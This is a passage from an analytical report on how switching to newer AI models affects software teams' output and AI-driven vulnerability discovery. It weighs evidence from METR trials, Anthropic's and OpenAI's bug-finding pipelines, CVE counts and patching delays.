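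Token counts are also a poor measure of effects. If a team replaces a model and gets better code for the same number of tokens, the total doesn't change. Demirer and colleagues found no unusual change in OpenRouter's total after the major releases of 2025, apart from Grok Code Fast 1. A modest change would have been hard to detect anyway, because the total was growing so fast. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, or about 30 per cent a month. At that pace, a one-off rise of 10 per cent is the same size as eleven days of ordinary growth. Over the same period, traffic to closed models from the four leading US developers grew almost fortyfold, but their share fell from 64 to 23 per cent, so a forecaster who looked only at switching between Claude models would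 miss most of the market.

### What goes wrong in a switch

A fast switch can make things worse. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed older models, including the popular GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu on the same day. People who had built habits and prompts around GPT-4o complained loudly, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. GPT-5's automatic model switcher also malfunctioned on the first day, so the model seemed weaker than it was. Companies that used OpenAI's API could go back to the older models, which were still available there.

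Instructions written for an old model can make a new one perform worse. Cursor, an AI code editor, used a prompt that told models to be thorough when gathering information about a codebase. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, this had helped earlier models, but GPT-5 already gathered information readily, and on small tasks the instruction led it to search repeatedly. Cursor's engineers had to soften the wording. A team with a hundred such prompts may need a month to revise them, even if switching the model setting takes only a minute.

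Arize's *What we learned testing 7 models under the same agent harness* reports a test of what changes when a team replaces only the model. Arize sells tools for testing and monitoring AI systems, so it benefits if readers conclude that model swaps need testing, but it describes its method in detail. Its engineers built a fictional software project on GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code, and wrote 19 tasks about it, such as counting the open bugs or finding proposed changes that nobody had reviewed. Each of the seven models attempted every task ten times with the same instructions, tools and scoring.

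| Model | Correct | Seconds per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 83.5% | 17.0 | 2.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 16.1 | 1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 9.5 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 20.2 | 5.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 28.7 | 2.64 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 32.2 | 3.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 18.4 | 3.39 |

The best and worst models differed by only 5.5 percentage points in correctness, but the slowest took more than three times as long as the fastest, and the number of tool calls varied by a factor of four. A team that moved from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.5 would get slightly fewer right answers, wait almost twice as long for them and send more than twice as many requests to GitHub. If its harness stopped any task after 15 seconds, the switch would break the product despite the similar correctness scores. Arize concludes that model swaps "behave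 more like product migrations" than like changes to a setting. The upgrade from Sonnet 4.0 to 4.6 was much less disruptive because the newer model was faster and made fewer tool calls.

With 190 attempts per model, chance alone would typically move each correctness score by about three points, so the ranking means little. To detect a real five-point fall four times out of five, a team would need around 1,000 independent attempts with each model. Even at GPT-5's 32 seconds per task, 1,000 attempts would take about nine hours if run one after another, and the team can run many at once. A team could therefore reach a decision on release day, but only if it already has the tasks and the automatic scoring.

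Arize also repeated the tasks with most of the harness removed, and every model did worse. Sonnet 4.6, the best of the seven in the full harness, fell to 77.2 per cent, below Sonnet 4.0 at 80.4. Upgrading from Sonnet 4.0 to 4.6 therefore looked like a small gain in the full harness and a small loss in the reduced one, though both differences could be due to chance. The reduced harness allowed at most eight rounds of tool calls, and 13 attempts hit that limit, 12 of them by Gemini models, including eight by Gemini 3 Flash. Getting all eight right would have made up only about half of Gemini 3 Flash's 8.7-point drop, but the cap is an example of how a rule that looks harmless can suit one model and obstruct another.

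Mozilla's easy swap is consistent with this evidence because Mozilla automatically checked every finding, so a new model that behaved oddly would have produced fewer confirmed bugs instead of a broken product. Arize's tasks were also simple lookups that every model mostly got right, so a stronger model could not do much better. Switching models is most dangerous for pipelines that send their output straight to customers without a dependable check.

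### Does the team produce more?

There is less evidence that a new model raises a software team's output than that teams switch models. Most studies compare work with AI to work without it, rather than comparing a team's output before and after a new model's release.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, with tools from early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The second trial, reported in METR (2026), began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 newcomers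 took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

Those intervals all include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they kept certain tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true gain is probably larger than the estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6 per cent speed-up overall, and 12 per cent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers have some idea of where AI helps, and the tasks they held back may well have been the ones with the largest gains.

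People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI in early 2026, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. This difference could arise if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that nobody badly needs. Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. A separate analysis by METR (2026) of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, a coding agent, estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. Its author regards these figures as a soft upper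 limit on the real gain.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code each of the company's engineers merged per day held constant from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, compares the rise with the models Anthropic's staff had at the time. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when they probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It reached 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026, when they had Mythos Preview, and 8 times in the second quarter.

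The biggest step, a factor of 2.3, coincided with a much stronger model and came before Anthropic announced that model outside the company. A developer's own engineers can switch to a model before its release, so the developer's internal figures may be an early sign of what other well-prepared teams will see. But quarterly averages can't separate the model's effect from that of other changes in those months, including better harnesses and more practice.

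Output also grows more slowly than the amount of code. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else they do (a Cobb–Douglas function). If everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The jump from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old amount of code raises output from 1.6 to 2.4 times its old level, an increase of about half.

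Kwa shows that the overall gain depends little on how code and other work combine. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and experiments, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding became about 23 times as fast and freed many hours for other work. If code can largely replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough to explain the same rise. The overall gain is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases.

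The quality of the extra code matters more. Developers in METR's first trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold one. But wordy code inflates the figures for every recent quarter, so it can explain a jump between two quarters only if the newer model is much wordier than the older one, which Kwa doubts. Computing power also limits progress. Using a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that 2.8 times the output per researcher would speed up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of about 1.8.

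METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve. The assessment took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

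OpenAI's public Codex repository provides some evidence as well. Epoch AI, a research group, asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to it. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours of work by this measure. The estimates are rough, but a team can measure its own work better with estimated hours than with lines of code.

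### A worked estimate

In a typical month, a hypothetical team of twelve engineers at a payments company merges changes that would have taken 2,000 hours to write without AI. The team groups this work by the tools it uses and records the first check that each group fails.

| Part of the work | Hours per month | First failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, projects with good tests | 600 | None |
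| Coding assistant that offers new models on release day | 400 | None |
| Coding assistant whose supplier takes two weeks | 200 | Availability |
| Coding agent, old project with few tests | 200 | Test suite |
| Coding agent on payment code, approved for one named model | 300 | Permissions |
| Code written by hand | 300 | No model to change |

The team uses AI for 1,700 of the 2,000 hours, so its adoption would be 85 per cent in a survey. Only 1,000 of the 2,000 hours are spent on work that can switch models at once, so the ready share is 0.5. Counting changes instead of hours would have given a different share, because the coding assistants handle many tiny edits.

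The reviewers come last, and they can keep up with at most 2,400 hours' worth of changes a month. If a new model raises output by 60 per cent wherever the team can use it, the ready part grows from 1,000 to 1,600 hours and the total from 2,000 to 2,600. The reviewers can approve only 2,400 of those hours, so the team ships 20 per cent more in the first month instead of 30 per cent.

The table also shows that review time is the first thing to fix. If the slower supplier delivers after two weeks, the share of work on the new model rises to 0.6, and if the security team finishes its approval after six weeks, it reaches 0.75. Neither step would increase what the team ships, because its reviewers already had no spare time on the first day. If the security team approved the supplier rather than a single model, the ready share for the next release would rise to 0.65, but the team would still need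 more review time to benefit.

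## Separating the model's contribution from the harness, the budget and the backlog

To forecast what the next release will do for a team that already has a pipeline, we need to know how much of the past gains came from better models. This is hard to work out, because a team that switches models has often also improved its harness, rented more machines or started on code that nobody had searched before. If a better model caused a jump in results, the next release may bring another. A jump that came from unsearched code will fade as the team works through that code, and one that came from spending will last as long as the team keeps spending.

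### Five causes and a test for each

| Possible cause of the jump | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| A better model | Run the old and new models in the same harness, on the same version of the code, for the same money |
| A better harness | Run one model in the old harness and in the new one |
| More spending | Give the old model the new, larger budget |
| A backlog of old flaws | Run the old model on code that no model has searched yet |
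| A different model noticing different things | Run the old model a second time, and compare what this adds with what the new model adds |

"The same money" should cover staff time as well as computing. An equal number of tokens is not a fair substitute, because models differ in price and in how many tokens they use for a task. The team should count only flaws it has confirmed, because otherwise a model that reports more false alarms will look better.

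An increase in the number of flaws found can't always be divided between the model and the harness. Suppose a team finds 10 flaws a month with its old model and old harness. The new model alone would raise this to 20, the new harness alone to 30, and the two together to 120. Swapping the model adds 90 flaws a month if the team has already installed the new harness, but only 10 if it hasn't. Both figures are correct, because each improvement makes the other more useful. A team already using the new harness should therefore expect the new model to quadruple its findings, from 30 to 120, while a team still on the old harness should expect them to double.

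The backlog needs a separate test because clearing it can look like an effect of a new model. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that any recent model could find, and a team finds 30 per cent of the remainder each month. It finds 300 in the first month, 210 in the second and 147 in the third. If the search started with a new model, the team could wrongly attribute the first 300 findings to that model's greater ability. The later decline doesn't show that the flaws were a backlog any model could have found, since a stronger model can also use up the flaws that only it can find. To distinguish the two explanations, the team has to try the old model on code that hasn't been searched yet.

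### Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities

The number of published vulnerabilities rose steeply after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI counts the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. The monthly record before the announcement was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, five times the old record.

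The timing fits a model effect, but money and effort rose in the same months. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to the model, and OpenAI started programmes of its own. Harnesses were improving too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes one of the company's programmes, in which a team built a reusable pipeline that extracts patterns from old CVEs and searches other projects for similar flaws.

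Epoch AI considers it almost certain that flaws became easier to find, but says that greater interest in looking for them may explain part of the rise in the number found. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that earlier models might have found the same vulnerabilities if somebody had paid for the search.

Comparing the organisations that had Mythos Preview with similar ones that didn't would account for the general rise in interest, but not for spending, because the credits came with the access.

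The series also measures publication, which can come months after discovery, and organisations revise their records, which raised the earlier record from about 440 to about 490. A little of the rise may also be a bookkeeping change, because Mozilla switched to separate advisories. These factors are unlikely to account for a fivefold increase, but the series can't show how much of that increase would have happened with the models of early 2026 and the same budget.

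### Code that other tools had already searched

The curl library, which programs use to transfer data over the internet, had a much smaller backlog by contrast. It is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software, and Epoch AI notes that its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding issues than the earlier tools.

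Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if curl had very few flaws left. To distinguish between these explanations, somebody would have to plant new flaws in curl and test which models find them. Restoring old flaws would be easier, but descriptions of those may be in a model's training data.

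The result for Firefox was different. Several models had already searched it when OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown bugs there, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The earlier searches had presumably left fewer bugs that were easy to find, so the 81 count somewhat in favour of the new model. But Firefox is far larger than curl, its engineers add code all the time, and OpenAI was also searching with different tools.

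Comparing two systems is also difficult when one searches after the other, because even a worse system can find flaws that the first one missed. FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, was one of Anthropic's showcases for Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE searched the same code after Anthropic had finished and found three more vulnerabilities, according to its founder, Stanislav Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. This may support Fort's claim that AISLE's system can match Mythos, but a fair test would start both systems on the same untouched version of the code and count what each finds and misses.

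### Small models on isolated code

AISLE had already challenged Anthropic more directly. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving small, cheap models only the pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found its most famous flaws. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, which copied data from the network into a space too small to hold it. All eight models spotted this in a single call, without tools. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens.

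A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. Finding it requires noticing that very large numbers wrap around and become negative, so two contradictory conditions can both hold. One of the eight models worked out the whole chain. Another, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concludes that security ability is "jagged", with no single best model, and that a company's advantage lies in the system it builds around its models.

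However, the test left out the search, since somebody had already found the right function among the many thousands in an operating system. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models also got hints about what to look for, and adds that many well-known sceptics had cited AISLE's result.

A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded by running six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. At those rates, a search of a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, would flag all ten and about 6,660 sound ones. A real search would do better, because ordinary functions should cause fewer false alarms than a recently repaired one. Still, success on an isolated function is weak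 evidence of success on a whole program.

Fort accepts that the experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own, and sees the false alarms as a reason to build a good system around the model. In the discussion of the essay, Fort complained that critics were confusing these "toy experiments" with AISLE's real product.

AISLE's product is better evidence for the importance of the harness. It has been running since mid-2025 with a mixture of models, and has found more than 180 vulnerabilities that received CVEs, including all 12 in one release of the encryption library OpenSSL. So a well-built harness could find serious flaws in heavily tested code well before Mythos Preview existed. But this doesn't show how much a ready team would gain by switching to Mythos Preview. To measure that, AISLE would have to run Mythos Preview in its own harness and compare it with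 the usual models on the same code for the same money.

AISLE sells its system, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic has the opposite interest. AISLE also told Axios that it can search well-protected code at a fraction of the cost of brute-force methods (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026).

### Different models, or just different runs?

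The security company Echo tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the same harness, code and checking process. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings about three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives and other invalid reports, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by just one.

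Echo concludes that the choice of model decides which flaws a team sees. If so, almost any change of model would cause a burst of new findings, even if the new model were no better than the old one, and the team could get the same burst by running both models.

But chance alone could produce these numbers. Suppose the code contains 297 issues and each run of any model has a 16 per cent chance of finding each one. Three runs would then find about 121 issues in total. About 101 would turn up once, 19 twice and one all three times. Echo got almost exactly this result, so three runs of the same model could have produced it.

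This doesn't prove that the models are interchangeable. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so repeated runs of one model should overlap more than this simple calculation implies. Echo could test whether the models differ by running each one several times. If two runs of Mythos 5.1 overlap much more than a Mythos run and a Sol run do, the models find different flaws.

Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, ran each scan five times. Of the vulnerability reports that only language models made, nearly half appeared in just one of the five runs. A team that runs its old and new models once each will therefore often attribute to the new model a difference that is due to chance.

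In *Beyond Fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs tested four models, and only two of 53 categories of vulnerability turned up with all four. SRLabs had not confirmed these findings, and one model had searched only one of the two codebases. SRLabs argues that a well-designed process improves every model so much that the differences between models become secondary.

Echo's test also didn't give each model the same budget. The search cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos had the most confirmed findings overall, but Sol led on one project, and Echo could have run Sol ten times for the price of one Mythos run. If each run found a random 16 per cent of the issues, ten runs would find 83 per cent of them. Real runs miss many of the same issues each time, so ten would find fewer than that, but the extra findings could easily change which model came first.

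### Old and new models in OpenAI's Linux pipeline

OpenAI came closer to the comparison that a ready team needs. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automatic pipeline that searches the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Scout and analyst agents look for flaws, and later stages validate each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and generate a patch. A single run validated 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026).

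The model was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to approved customers the next day. It reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. Bot Mutiny reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 in the same harness, so the newer model exploited 5.7 times as many.

The difference in exploits shows the effect of the model at a fixed budget only if OpenAI spent similar amounts on both models, and Bot Mutiny doesn't give the cost of the Sol run. If that run cost only about $210,000, both models produced the same number of exploits per dollar. Even then, Sol might not have matched the other model's total with the same budget, because the easiest flaws are found first and each further dollar usually finds fewer.

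Part of the gap may also come from refusals. OpenAI trains its general models to refuse some security work that its specialised models will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced security requests, such as developing chains of exploits, while the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95 per cent. Sol wrote 166 exploits in the Linux pipeline, so it didn't refuse everything there. But if it refused even a third of the steps, some of the 5.7 reflects refusals rather than a difference in ability.

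Comparing the two specialised models avoids most of that problem. On ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 per cent and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, 1.5 times as much. That ratio is far below 5.7, but the two figures needn't conflict, because a factor of 1.5 at each of four independent stages would multiply to about five.

Both models faced the same kernel, so the backlog matters less for comparing them than for interpreting the total of 948 flaws. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel flaws*, notes that people were already discussing a third of them in public. Other AI systems had also been working on the kernel, and TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

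OpenAI's costs also show that spending could easily explain the rise in Epoch AI's series. In July the 21 organisations published about 2,000 more serious CVEs than in their highest month before Mythos Preview. At $1,280 each, finding 2,000 flaws would cost $2.6 million. If Sol's 166 exploits also cost $1.2 million in total, each cost about $7,200, and at that rate 2,000 flaws would cost $14.5 million. Both sums are small compared with the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered. Flaws in other software may cost more or less to find than flaws in Linux, but somebody willing to pay could have produced a large rise in CVEs without the best model.

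### Other swaps with the harness held still

Anthropic ran an experiment that removes the search and the backlog. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and Anthropic asked it to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, and partly succeeded another 29 times.

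At Opus 4.6's success rate, producing 181 exploits would have taken around 90 times as many attempts. A modest difference in budget can't explain a gap that large. But the result applies only to writing exploits, and the exploits attacked the engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, provides a smaller piece of evidence on finding flaws. He used a short script that asked Claude Code to look for vulnerabilities in each file of the Linux kernel. daily.dev's *Claude Code used to find remotely exploitable Linux kernel vulnerability* reports that Opus 4.6 found significantly more than models released only months earlier. One of the flaws had been in the kernel for 23 years. The harness was so simple that little besides the model could have improved, but "significantly more" is vague, and nothing indicates that the runs cost the same.

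Irregular, a security lab whose tests AI developers cite in their safety reports, compared two of OpenAI's general models on real software with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges in the same version of the test. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. On a separate test of long attacks, the success rate rose from 27 per cent for Sol to 59 per cent for Astra. Because both are general models, they differ less in security training than the models in the Linux comparison.

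Budgets cause the same problem in ordinary programming. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, by the security company Endor Labs, compares Astra and Sol on the same tasks in the same coding tool. The share of solutions that worked rose from 67.6 per cent with Sol to 82.1 per cent with Astra, and the share that was also secure rose from 20.1 to 34.1 per cent. But Astra took longer and used more tokens, so switching models also changed the spending, which Endor Labs hadn't intended. A team with a monthly limit would have had to do fewer tasks, and its total gain could have been much smaller than those scores suggest.

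### Applying the tests to Firefox

Between February and April 2026, Mozilla's monthly fixes rose from 61 to 423 while its harness, the scale of its search and its model all changed. Mozilla's engineers left the harness essentially unchanged when they swapped the model, so harness improvements probably explain little of the rise from March to April. The finished harness may still have increased the new model's contribution.

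Scale is harder to rule out as an explanation. The pipeline ran several models in April, and by Mozilla's engineers' rough split, Mythos Preview was credited with about eight times as many fixes as the other models combined. If it also used eight times as much computing as they did, it produced no more fixes per unit of computing. We can't tell whether it did without the hours and cost for each model.

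The backlog also differed between models. Anthropic's first search with Opus 4.6 should have left fewer easy flaws for its successor. But Mozilla's own harness at first looked only for sandbox escapes, so Mythos Preview may have been the first model to search much of Firefox thoroughly for other kinds of flaws. The delay between finding and fixing flaws makes the models' contributions harder to separate, since a flaw that Opus 4.6 found at the end of March could have been fixed in April.

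Mozilla could still run the missing comparison by taking the source code from the day before the swap, drawing 500 files at random, and running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on them three times each, in the current harness and with the same budget. It would then count the confirmed flaws, leaving out any that had since become public and might be in a model's training data. Finally, it would run Opus again with three times the budget. If Opus then caught up with Mythos Preview, spending was the main cause of the difference, but if it levelled off well below, the main cause was the model.

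Until somebody does this, the April jump is good evidence of what a new model, a finished pipeline and a large search can do together. It is weaker evidence of the model's own contribution, although the model probably contributed something, since the rise was sudden and came within a month of the swap.

### Which cases support a model effect

| Case | Model effect at a fixed budget? | What the source sells |
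|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: exploits for known Firefox flaws | Yes, for writing exploits | The models |
| OpenAI: Linux kernel | Yes, if both runs had similar budgets | The models |
| Irregular: Astra and Sol | Probably, if the costs were similar | Security testing |
| Endor Labs: programming tasks | Unclear, because Astra used more time and tokens | Security tools |
| Mozilla: April 2026 | Likely, but of unknown size | A browser, not models |
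| Echo: three models | Unclear, because costs differed tenfold | Security products |
| AISLE: isolated code | Not tested | A rival to Mythos-based searching |
| Epoch AI: monthly CVEs | Can't tell | Neither models nor security tools |
| curl | No sign of one, but few flaws may have remained | Neither models nor security tools |

The two clearest results come from companies that sell the winning model, so outside replication would be useful, although a company's choice of tests could explain a factor of 1.5 much more easily than a factor of 90. In June, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. The Linux comparison, made five months later with a newer model, makes an advantage in finding flaws more likely, though the count of 948 against 166 combines finding flaws with exploiting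 them.

The two skills are also connected, because a model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, so staff spend less time on false alarms. Cloudflare, which sells security services, tested Mythos Preview on its own code and found it clearly better at combining several flaws into a working proof. The company had earlier found that hedged, speculative reports far outnumbered solid ones and used up its engineers' attention. If a team's budget goes mostly to engineers' time, a new model can raise the number of confirmed flaws per dollar by proving the flaws it finds, even if it finds no more than the old one.

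## Following the effect through to patches and attacks

After a model finds a software flaw, someone has to confirm it, report it to the software's maintainers, and write and release a patch. The people who run the software are safer only once they install that patch. Even then, the finding has prevented an attack only if an attacker would have used the flaw. Swapping in a new model can speed up the start of this process on release day, but in 2026 the later steps changed much less.

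### From a finding to a report

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of the early steps. It uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and publishes running totals on a dashboard. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of them and had confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

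The queue for review is growing quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates as of 8 October, about 6,000 of them reviewed. Less than four weeks later, the models had added nearly 9,000 candidates, while reviewers had got through only a few hundred. Even at 1,000 reviews a month, roughly the average pace up to October, reviewing the 31,590 candidates still waiting would take more than two and a half years.

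Reports of confirmed flaws are also delayed. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more. It sent another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything in bulk.

Skipping the review passes the work to the maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but low in severity. The outside firms' 94.2 per cent confirmation rate is therefore a poor guide to what a maintainer will accept. It covers only the findings they reviewed, a sixth of the total, and it counts as valid both duplicates and bugs that the maintainer won't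 fix.

Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and has become the main outside auditor of Anthropic's figures.

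Some findings lose their value while they wait. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,650 in November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so many of these may have been duplicates for months.

### From a report to a patch

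Anthropic's dashboard and ledger differ on patching. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and from Garrity, who counted the ledger's fixed entries in June.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
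| Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 (June) | 202 | 217 |

In November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The number of fixes had risen by only 15 since September, which VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats as a sign of failure. Anthropic's dashboard total rose by 208 over the same two months. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German news analysis, explains that VulnCheck used only the ledger's status labels, while the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report.

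On the dashboard's figures, patching rose by about a quarter, from about 90 flaws a month over the summer to about 115 a month in the autumn. Over the same periods, the number of new candidates rose more than sevenfold, from under 900 a month to about 6,500. Neither count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found with Mythos Preview in their own products and patched without reporting them to Anthropic's ledger, so both understate the total effect.

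Firefox moved much faster because Mozilla controlled the search, the review and the release, and more than 100 people contributed code. Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, which had not planned for them. Anthropic wrote in its May update, in a passage reposted by longform.social, that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Microsoft's figures are another sign that a large company can quickly produce more patches. It fixed 974 flaws in September, its largest monthly batch up to then, according to CyberScoop, and more than 1,400 in October. But it releases most patches on one Tuesday a month, and a fix that misses one date usually waits for the next. Even an instant improvement in the search for flaws would therefore reach customers in monthly steps.

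Anthropic is about to put more pressure on this stage. It used to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent in January 2027. The company argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can count on it staying private for three months. Anthropic will include a patch with the report where it can, and will agree to longer timelines for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. Shorter deadlines may well speed up patching, but where they don't, more unpatched flaws will become public.

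### From a patch to a protected computer

Organisations often take months to install released patches. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the median time to fix a flaw is 87 days if attackers are known to have used it and 107 days if not. Tenable (2026) cites a shorter median of 43 days from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, up from 32 the year before. The two studies presumably cover different organisations and flaws.

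Moody's used data from February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its figures therefore describe how quickly organisations installed patches before the surge in discoveries, and can't show whether they have since sped up or fallen further behind.

The delay also depends on the product. Firefox updates itself by default, so Mozilla's April fixes probably reached most users within weeks. A hospital or factory may have to test a patch on its own equipment and schedule a time to switch the machines off. To shorten the delay, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since June required federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, as KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) describes.

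### Why the search speeds up first

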